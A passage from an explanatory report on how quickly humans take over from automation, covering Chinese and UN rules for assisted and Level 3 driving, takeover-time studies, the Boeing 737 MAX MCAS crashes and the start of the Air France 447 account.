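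The standard has separate requirements for single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and covers data recording, user manuals and driver training. Testers will assess cars on tracks and public roads. 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports that the standard is more detailed than UN Regulation 171, the international rule for Level 2 systems, on where a system may operate, how it monitors the driver and what the manufacturer must tell users.

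Some drivers had learned to hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register the pull as a driver's hands. The new standard requires in-cabin monitoring and steering wheels that can sense human skin, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The article also describes a crash in Jiangxi in October 2025, in which a Changan car using driver assistance ran into a broken-down semi-trailer and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. An official report on that crash mainly blamed over-reliance on the system and distraction.

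Better monitoring may help prevent crashes like that one. The driver in Tongling responded within about a second of the warning, so if she was already watching the road, monitoring would have helped much less. She needed the car to detect the barrier earlier, brake for it or approach the roadworks more slowly.

The ministry began work on the mandatory standard in 2024, before the Tongling crash, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems in intelligent connected* (2026). The crash therefore did not start the process, though it may have hastened the rules or made them stricter. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an AI-generated summary, reports that the crash led regulators to finalise stricter rules.

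### How long drivers take to respond

The 2.7-second average comes from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which combined 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their standard deviation across experiments and conditions was 1.45 seconds. Individual response times vary more than this because drivers within the same experiment also differ.

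Much of the range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In an experiment by de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In one by Politis and colleagues (2018), participants had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Neither figure is a good estimate of how long a distracted driver needs in an emergency.

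Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative because only one condition changes. The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at a screen or page without holding it | 0.29 s slower |
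| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration are less certain because each is based on five or fewer studies. Even so, the type of alert seems to matter about as much as whether the driver is holding a phone. A driver has to be looking towards a dashboard light to notice it, but can notice a sound or a vibrating seat while looking elsewhere.

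Drivers also take over much faster when the situation is urgent. They averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, mostly ones with no more than eight seconds before a collision, and 3.95 seconds where there was little or no risk of one. Age had no consistent effect. Traffic slowed drivers down in an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), cited by Liang and colleagues. Young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because in traffic they had to check whether the next lane was free.

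Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to increase the spread. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so extending the time budget only by the increase in the mean will not protect the slowest drivers. In the illustrative lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of 3 seconds, the slowest 1% take more than 9.6 seconds. If holding a phone adds 1.33 seconds to the mean and the spread grows in proportion, that threshold rises by nearly four seconds, to 13.4.

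Drivers can take much longer to respond when nothing is urgent. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined non-critical handovers, in which the car asked drivers to resume control with no obstacle ahead. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest response shows that a takeover request alone doesn't make everyone respond promptly, but that driver had no reason to hurry and may not have needed 25.7 seconds.

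### Why more time makes drivers slower

In the same paper, Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that average takeover times rose with the time budget. With budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, drivers took 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, or 38% to 51% of the time they had.

The most likely reason is that people use extra time when they have it. A driver with seven seconds can put down a phone, check the mirrors and decide whether to brake or change lanes before touching the controls. With three seconds, the same driver may brake at once and decide what else to do afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating how fast drivers can respond from how fast they are motivated to respond. Most experiments measure a mixture of the two.

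Part of the effect may come from how researchers calculate averages. With three seconds of warning, a driver who would have taken five seconds to respond crashes first. If the researchers leave out that driver, the average response time falls even though nobody has responded faster.

Drivers' reactions don't keep slowing as the time budget grows. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds to respond. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference between budgets of 4 and 7 seconds. Most drivers seem to begin acting within a few seconds even when they have much longer, which leaves them the remaining time to understand the situation.

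This makes it risky to derive a time budget directly from measured takeover times. Drivers given four seconds respond in about two partly because they have only four, so their response time doesn't show that four seconds is generous.

### Taking the wheel and driving well

The SU7 driver's response would have counted as unusually fast in most takeover experiments, yet the crash killed three people. By 22:44:25 she had applied 22 degrees of steering and pressed the brake pedal to 31%. Both were well past the usual thresholds for a first conscious input, so an experimenter would have recorded a takeover time of about a second.

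Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers 5 or 7 seconds of warning at 120 km/h, close to the SU7's speed. The drivers first acted after an average of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, respectively, but the researchers recommended at least 7 seconds of warning. Even with 7 seconds, drivers had low situation awareness. Liang and colleagues use the term "rush control" for when a driver is forced to respond before understanding the situation.

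Looking at a screen delays a driver's first input by only 0.29 seconds on average, which makes sense because grabbing the wheel requires only hands and a signal to take over. But to choose a safe lane, the driver also needs to know whether there is a motorcycle in the next one, and someone who has been reading may have stopped checking several minutes earlier.

Researchers also recommend different time budgets partly because they disagree about what a good takeover is. Yin and Pan (2020) asked older people about their experience and found they preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. Wan and Wu (2018) wanted takeovers that were efficient as well as safe, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues tabulate recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, for speeds between 60 and 130 km/h.

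### What simulators can't measure

Almost all of this evidence comes from driving simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. A simulator lets researchers put an obstacle in front of drivers without endangering them, but the participants know they are safe and usually expect something to happen. The second takeover in an experiment is about a second faster than the first, which suggests that expectation and practice matter a lot. An owner may have little of either after driving for months without an urgent request.

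The realism of the simulator made no significant difference to takeover times in the meta-analysis. This is mildly reassuring, but it mostly compares simulators with each other and can't show that people respond the same way on a road. Drowsiness and long automated drives probably slow people down, but the meta-analysis could not include either factor because too few of the studies had documented them.

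Drivers do not always respond more slowly in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) collected from four manufacturers. That is less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But manufacturers' test drivers are usually trained, and their job is to watch for trouble. Their times may indicate how quickly an attentive supervisor would respond at Level 2, but they are a poor guide to an ordinary owner watching a film at Level 3.

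### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, is the main international rule for Level 3 cars on motorways. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. It is best known for giving the driver ten seconds to respond, but what the car must do in that time matters at least as much.

If the car can predict that it will have to hand over control, for example because the motorway is ending, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

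The car may then slow down, but it must continue to steer, keep its distance and avoid collisions while the driver prepares to take over. Within four seconds, it must make the takeover request more insistent. The driver can take control at any time by steering or braking firmly enough.

If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over. Stopping takes at least 4 seconds and 35 m from 60 km/h, and at least 9 seconds and 163 m from 130 km/h. A car that holds 130 km/h during the ten-second wait therefore needs to issue its request at least 524 m before a foreseeable limit.

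The car need not wait for the driver in two situations. After a severe failure of the automation or the vehicle, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The automation may then be unable to meet all the usual requirements, so the driver may have the least support when the car is in the worst condition. If a collision is imminent, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering away if appropriate.

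The second exception makes a ten-second period workable. At 116 km/h a car covers 322 m in ten seconds. The SU7 gave its warning roughly 60 to 120 m from the barrier, so it would have had to detect the barrier about three to five times as far away to warn the driver ten seconds before impact. Sensors can't always do that at night, and no sensor can detect another car's swerve into the lane before it happens. The regulation deals with this by requiring the automation to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed at which it is allowed to operate.

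Measuring the Tongling crash against a ten-second rule is misleading. TechNode contrasted the SU7's warning with Chinese guidelines from September 2024, which suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. Those guidelines were probably the recommended standard for automated driving published that month, which did not cover Level 2 systems. A Level 2 car does not have to give ten seconds because its driver is supposed to be watching the road already, so its warning can be much shorter than one for a driver who is allowed to look away.

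### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds was enough for nearly everyone in the experiments to take the wheel. In the illustrative distribution, 0.8% of drivers take longer. If holding a phone slows them as calculated above, the share rises to about 4%. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's non-critical handovers took more than ten seconds, though they might have responded faster to a more insistent alarm.

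It is less clear that ten seconds is enough for a driver to understand the situation. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015), as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues (2017) reviewed 17 studies and concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, though they warned that this depends on the driver and the circumstances. Wu and colleagues suggested 15 seconds, based on a more recent experiment.

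But when a driver responds late under Regulation 157, the car stops in its lane and can wait there without the driver's help, so a late response does not normally mean a collision. Stopping is much better than hitting a barrier, but other traffic is still moving, and both Ford crashes began with a car that had stopped in a motorway lane. Some of the late drivers would also take over before the car had stopped.

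Drivers who respond too early may be harder to protect. Someone startled by the alarm can grab the wheel after one second and swerve, taking over from the car before understanding why the alarm sounded. More warning time does not prevent this, because the driver doesn't use it. The car could help by continuing to brake or by resisting a dangerous steering movement, a form of shared control.

A much longer warning would have drawbacks too. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues therefore favour adaptive time budgets, which change with the driver and the situation. Li and colleagues (2021), for instance, adjusted the budget according to how visually distracted the driver was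 and how often they had taken over before.

Adaptive budgets make sense for events the car can foresee, such as a motorway exit on its map. The car could issue its request earlier to someone holding a phone than to someone watching the road. Adaptive budgets would do little for a sudden obstacle. If a driver needs 15 seconds and the car detects the obstacle four seconds before impact, the automation has to act itself.

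### Level 3 cars on the road

In August 2026, China's industry ministry released its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automation, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the automation must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and must meet requirements for when and how it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. Xiaomi was among the companies that helped draft the standard.

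IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施* reports that Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over, since a fixed warning time such as ten seconds does not help a driver who has fainted. City News Service reports that manufacturers will bear some legal responsibility at Level 3, whereas they had often avoided blame for Level 2 crashes by arguing that the driver had failed to pay attention.

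Very few people have used a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024, both as options on expensive models. It is unclear whether either company still offers Level 3 on a new car in late 2026. In China, the ministry granted the first permits for two Level 3 passenger models in December 2025, but only for trials on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Most of the evidence on whether ten seconds is enough therefore still comes from people who knew they were in an experiment.

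## Boeing 737 MAX: a four-second assumption about pilots

Boeing certified the 737 MAX on the assumption that airline pilots would respond to a fault in its automatic trim within about four seconds. By comparison, UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a Level 3 car at least ten seconds to take over. Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 after the trim fault occurred, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 after the same fault. All 346 people on board the two flights died. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

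### How MCAS worked

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels on the tail. The pilot can also tilt the whole horizontal tail surface, called the stabiliser, with switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor. This is called trimming, and it lets the aircraft hold its attitude without any force on the column. If the aircraft is mistrimmed, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing.

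The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is high, the engines tend to push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wing loses lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabiliser to bring the nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

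MCAS ran only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version moved the stabiliser nose-down if the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. In the three flights compared below, the first movement lasted 9 or 10 seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started another nose-down movement five seconds after they released the switches.

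With a sensor stuck on a high reading, this cycle could repeat for the rest of the flight. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explained when it cleared the aircraft to fly again that a correction of any length reset the cycle. Even a tap on the trim switch therefore allowed another full input.

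MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, gives MCAS's rate as 0.27 degrees per second. The pilots' switches moved the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up. A ten-second MCAS input tilted it by 2.7 degrees, and a pilot had to hold the switch for 13.5 seconds to reverse that.

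### Three crews with the same fault

The left-hand sensor read far too high from around take-off on all three flights. The table follows the NTSB's account, which draws on the preliminary accident reports.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor reads higher than right by | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First nose-down input | 10 s | 10 s | 9 s |
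| First correction with the trim switches | After about 10 s | After about 10 s | After about 12 s, and only partial |
| Later nose-down inputs | Several, countered | One, then more than 20 in six minutes | One, countered; another in the last half-minute |
| Trim motor disconnected | Yes, and left off | Apparently not | Yes, then apparently reconnected |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed after 12 to 13 minutes | Crashed after 6 minutes |

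On the earlier Lion Air flight, the pilots countered several inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew flew the rest of the way by turning a cockpit wheel to move the stabiliser by hand. The NTSB's list of the faults the captain reported to an engineer after landing includes disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the trim problem.

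The next crew countered the first two inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again. They responded to each later input with the trim switches but did not fully undo the last few.

This crew must have become quicker with practice. More than 20 MCAS inputs in six minutes means that each cycle averaged less than 18 seconds. If an input ran for *t* seconds and the pilots then undid it completely, the cycle lasted *t* + (0.27 ÷ 0.2)*t* + 5 seconds. The average *t* was therefore below about 5.5 seconds, not far from the four seconds Boeing had assumed. Reacting faster did not save them, because they kept correcting MCAS and never switched it off.

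According to *Lion Air crash report raises issues over design, maintenance and crew errors*, a news summary of Indonesia's final report, the captain handed over control just before the fatal dive without properly briefing the first officer. If so, the first officer may have taken over without knowing how much trim was needed to counter each input, which the captain had been doing for minutes.

The Ethiopian captain undid only part of MCAS's first nose-down input, but all of the second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them after two inputs, sooner than the crew that survived. But the aircraft was still mistrimmed, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up trim movements from the pilots' switches about 32 seconds before impact. Those switches could have worked only if someone had reconnected the trim motor. Five seconds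 later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crew did not recover.

All three crews, including the one that survived, let the first input run for 9 or 10 seconds, although pressing the trim switch would have stopped it at any moment. The surviving crew countered the inputs until they recognised the pattern, then disconnected the motor and left it disconnected. Their earlier corrections probably kept the aircraft close enough to trim that they could use the hand wheel.

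### Where the four seconds came from

The four-second figure comes from FAA guidance for test pilots. When they test a flight-control failure, they are supposed to delay their recovery because, unlike airline pilots, they know the failure is coming. The delay is usually 1 second to recognise the failure and 3 seconds to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to have turned this delay into a prediction that an ordinary pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

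The four-second assumption made an MCAS fault look mild. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome. It moved more than twice as far during the first MCAS input on each of the three flights. Boeing had also shown that the aircraft handled acceptably when mistrimmed, but only by 0.6 degrees, which is how far the stabiliser moves in three seconds at the slower rate of the pilots' switches.

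The three-second reaction time goes back at least to FAA guidance of July 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The review found no studies that supported it and several that contradicted it. In FAA experiments, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) also found that active airline pilots took much longer than the time in the guidance, even for events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

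The optimistic assumption about pilots' response time also helped justify a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. US certification classes failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and requires stronger protection for the more serious classes. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it expected pilots to notice the movement and retrim immediately. A more serious rating could have required MCAS to check one sensor against the other.

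### The simulator pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had evidence against the assumption six years before the first crash. In November 2012 an engineer emailed colleagues about a simulator test in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a turn the pilot progressively tightens. One test pilot, helped by teamwork in the cockpit, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA uses that word for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

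The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption "that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained the email, found that Boeing mentioned the test in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing wrote in them that a typical reaction took four seconds and that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of giving these documents to the FAA.

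Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, said he had learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020. He also said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The same is true of many failures, and knowing it is not enough to estimate how many pilots would intervene in time.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes Boeing and the FAA, but the test result comes from Boeing's own documents. That result does not prove that a ten-second delay is always fatal, because a wind-up turn is more demanding than an ordinary climb, and all three airline crews waited about that long on their first input and survived it.

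The test does show that a pilot can take much longer than the typical time to respond. Two pilots are far too few to estimate a distribution, but one of them took more than twice as long as Boeing assumed. He was a professional test pilot in a test, so he had more reason to expect trouble than an airline crew would. Boeing kept the four-second figure anyway, which is the same mistake as designing a takeover request for the average driver.

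### Why the tests left out the alarms

When Boeing's pilots assessed an unwanted MCAS activation in the simulator, the engineers made the stabiliser move at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots could feel the column getting heavier and see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. It therefore did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor or the other effects of such a fault.

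In a real aircraft, one bad sensor set off several warnings as well as MCAS. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off on all three flights. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, which set off more alerts. The Ethiopian crew also had a master caution alert. MCAS activated only after the pilots had retracted the flaps, when they were already dealing with what looked like an instrument failure or a stall.

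These alarms pointed to three different checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser. The successful crew went through all three. The stick shaker was particularly misleading because it suggested that the nose was too high while MCAS was pushing it too low.

MCAS also did not look much like the runaway that pilots had learned to recognise. Boeing expected them to identify a continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS stopped after ten seconds or less, could be interrupted with the trim switches, and paused before starting again. Pilots were used to seeing the trim wheel move, because another system on the 737 routinely trims the aircraft while they fly by hand. Boeing had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval, so most crews did not know it existed.

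Boeing engineers raised the possibility of a bad sensor. One asked in December 2015 whether a single failure could mislead MCAS, and another asked in June 2016 what would happen if the reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Later that month, participants in a review meeting noted that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to a false reading. They concluded that MCAS was "small in comparison" and needed no redesign for this case, according to the minutes published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

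The engineers treated the alarms as separate effects, each of which a crew could handle, but every extra alarm takes some of the attention a pilot needs to understand the others. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that assumptions about how crews handle a false angle-of-attack reading had come from earlier aircraft, and that Boeing did not formally check them again after adding MCAS. On those earlier aircraft, the same fault could mislead the crew, but it did not cause MCAS to push the nose down.

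### A correct override that came too late

In the lorry example, the point of no return is a particular distance from the lorry, but on the MAX it depended on how far the stabiliser had moved and how fast the aircraft was flying. Pilots could postpone it for minutes by repeatedly retrimming, as the Lion Air crews did, but if they let the mistrim build up, they lost their options for recovery one after another.

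The control column was the first control the pilots lost, because a stabiliser tilted far enough has more effect than the elevators, and pulling back then no longer raises the nose. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, investigators of the Lion Air crash found in a simulator that the column became "too heavy" to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot did not counter. Two ten-second activations with five seconds between them take only about 25 seconds.

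Small errors could have the same effect more slowly. If a pilot undoes 2.2 degrees of each 2.7-degree input, half a degree remains each time. After five cycles the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, nearly as much as after one uncorrected input. In 2016 a Boeing engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety problem. Boeing's position was that repeated activation was no worse than a single one.

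Pilots could still use electric trim to recover the aircraft after the control column became too heavy, but only while the trim motor was connected, which also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser. The cutout switches disabled both MCAS and the pilots' electric trim. The pilots could then trim only with the hand wheel, which turned the stabiliser through cables and gears against the force of the air.

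The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the force needed to turn the trim wheel rises with both speed and mistrim, and could become significant if pilots took longer to respond than Boeing assumed. Air loads grow roughly with the square of speed, so flying 20% faster increases them by about 44% for the same mistrim. A nose-down aircraft also tends to speed up, so the wheel gets harder to turn the longer the crew takes.

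This explains how the Ethiopian crew could choose the right procedure and still not regain control. Disconnecting the motor stopped MCAS from adding to the mistrim but did not remove the existing mistrim. The review's finding about the wheel concerns the aircraft in general rather than that flight, but a wheel too stiff to turn would explain why someone apparently switched the motor back on. This restored the only control strong enough to fix the trim, but it also restored MCAS, which acted five seconds after the pilots' second brief correction.

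The safer order was to retrim electrically first and disconnect the motor afterwards. The NTSB summarises the procedure as holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and automatic throttles, using the cutout switches and then trimming by hand. It did not include electric retrimming as a separate step, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended giving that step more emphasis. The review's members also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces needed to turn the manual trim wheel, so it would not have revealed the problem with the wheel.

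### Should the crews have coped?

A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing officials defended MCAS to the American Airlines pilots' union, saying it did not depend on a single point of failure because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". They argued that the pilots should have followed the same runaway procedure whatever made the stabiliser move. *Case Study Lion Air 610*, on the aviation website Code7700, similarly describes the accident as apparently a simple trim runaway that opposite trim easily countered.

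The previous day's flight is the best evidence for this view. An ordinary airline crew who did not know about MCAS faced the same alarms in the same aircraft, found the right switches and landed. Indonesia's final report also criticised the crew of Lion Air 610. The first officer could not quickly find a checklist or carry out tasks that he should have memorised, and he had done poorly in training. Maintenance also contributed, because an earlier repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated and nobody caught the error. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) counts nine contributing factors in the final report.

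Pilots had more information by the time of the second crash. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered airlines to tell crews to use the runaway procedure and leave the motor disconnected if a false sensor reading moved the stabiliser. The order did not name MCAS, but Boeing described the system in a message three days later. An official of the pilots' union complained that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

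The NTSB answered the argument about training by pointing out that all three crews had responded differently and that none of them, including the one that landed, had behaved as Boeing assumed. It did not claim that the crews had done everything right. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly, partly because manufacturers must show that their controls and warnings minimise mistakes. Boeing had not tested the alarms together, so it had not shown this for MCAS. The Board also cited the principle that an aircraft should limit the consequences of human error.

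If the pilot is part of the system, the designer has to estimate how often the pilot will fail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a required probability of one in ten million for failures classed as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fails in this way once in 100,000 flight hours. Crews would have to cope 99 times out of 100 to keep the resulting accidents to one in ten million hours. If crews were that reliable and their results were independent, at least two crews would fail in only about one of every 3,400 groups of three.

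That calculation would be unfair if many other crews had handled the fault without anyone noticing. Three flights are too few to give a precise success rate, but they are hard to reconcile with a design that needed nearly every crew to succeed. The successful flight shows that a crew could override the automation, which is a much weaker claim than that nearly every crew would. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about crew response "turned out to be incorrect".

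### The redesign and the rules

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, so one false reading should not activate it. It acts once when the angle becomes high and cannot act again until the angle has come down. It also stops moving the stabiliser while the elevators can still counter it, so even if MCAS activates wrongly, the pilot should be able to hold the nose up with the column alone.

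While reviewing the redesign, Boeing and the FAA found that an extremely unlikely failure of the flight control computers would also have required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops wrong trim commands from these computers. It also standardized an alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed more training. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts checked the changes.

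Under the FAA's new requirement for the MAX, safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a better remedy than raising the assumed reaction time from four seconds to ten, because the redesign limits the fault's effects while the pilots work out what is happening.

That requirement applied to one aircraft type. In September 2019 the NTSB had asked the FAA to make manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners check their assumptions about pilot response against every alert that could accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and then add those methods to its rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further on timing, recommending that manufacturers justify a recognition and reaction time for each failure and that test pilots wait that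 long before recovering.

Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification in December 2020, and the FAA revised its general rules on system safety assessments in August 2024. It is unclear whether, by 2026, manufacturers of new airliners had to measure how long ordinary crews take to respond with all the alarms sounding, or could still assume four seconds.

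## Air France 447: minutes of height and no shared understanding

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than sixty times the four seconds that Boeing allowed for on the 737 MAX. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 ft over the Atlantic, when the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. The engines ran normally, and the fault that caused the disconnection had cleared within about a minute.

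Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. They recovered the recorders, which the French accident investigation authority (BEA) used to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### Ice in the speed probes

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the air pressure in the tube and the pressure of the undisturbed air outside. The A330 has three probes feeding three separate systems, so if one reading differs from the other two, the computers can ignore it. On this flight, ice crystals probably blocked more than one probe at about the same time, so comparing the readings no longer showed which to trust.

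In the BEA's example of a blocked probe on an A330 at this height, the indicated airspeed drops from 272 knots to 97 although the real speed has not changed. The altimeter also reads about 300 ft too low, which may have given the pilot a reason to pull up. These blockages generally last a minute or two, until the probe's heater clears the ice.

Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls changed mode. An A330 normally flies in "normal law", in which computers limit what the pilot's stick can do, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The controls switched to a form of "alternate law", which lacks that protection. In this mode, the stick also moves the ailerons directly, so the aircraft responds differently in roll.

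A Level 3 car keeps driving for at least ten seconds after an ordinary takeover request. The A330's autopilot handed over control without any such delay, leaving the crew to fly an aircraft with unfamiliar handling, at night, among storm clouds.

The crew did not need to do much, though. An aircraft in steady cruise stays close to steady if nobody changes its pitch (the angle of the nose to the horizon) or its thrust, so the procedure for unreliable airspeed is to set a known pitch and thrust from memory, then look up more exact values in a table. This is about as close as an airliner can get to a fallback state, although a pilot still has to fly the aircraft.

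### From cruise to impact

The captain had left for his rest break about eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying, and a more experienced copilot on the left was monitoring.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects; the flying pilot takes control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
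| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 44 s | The nose is back down to about 6° |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls up |
| About 1 min | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 ft; all three speed readings now agree |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, at about 35,000 ft; within seconds the stall warning stops |
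| About 2 min 12 s | The flying pilot pushes the nose down; the stall warning starts again |
| 3 min 27 s | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 ft |
| 4 min 12 s | Ground proximity warnings begin |
| 4 min 23 s | Impact, at a descent rate of nearly 11,000 ft per minute |

The flying pilot's first pull caused most of the harm. He raised the nose from about 2.5° to 11° in ten seconds while making large left and right movements to control the roll. The aircraft climbed 3,000 ft and lost speed as it did so. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 ft, an A330 has a true airspeed of about 461 knots, and climbing 3,000 ft without extra thrust would reduce it by about 80 knots.

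### The stall, and the warning that stopped

A wing stalls, and loses lift, when its angle of attack is too large for the air to follow the upper surface. Pilots recover by lowering the nose until the angle is small again. Adding thrust while holding the nose up does not reduce the angle enough.

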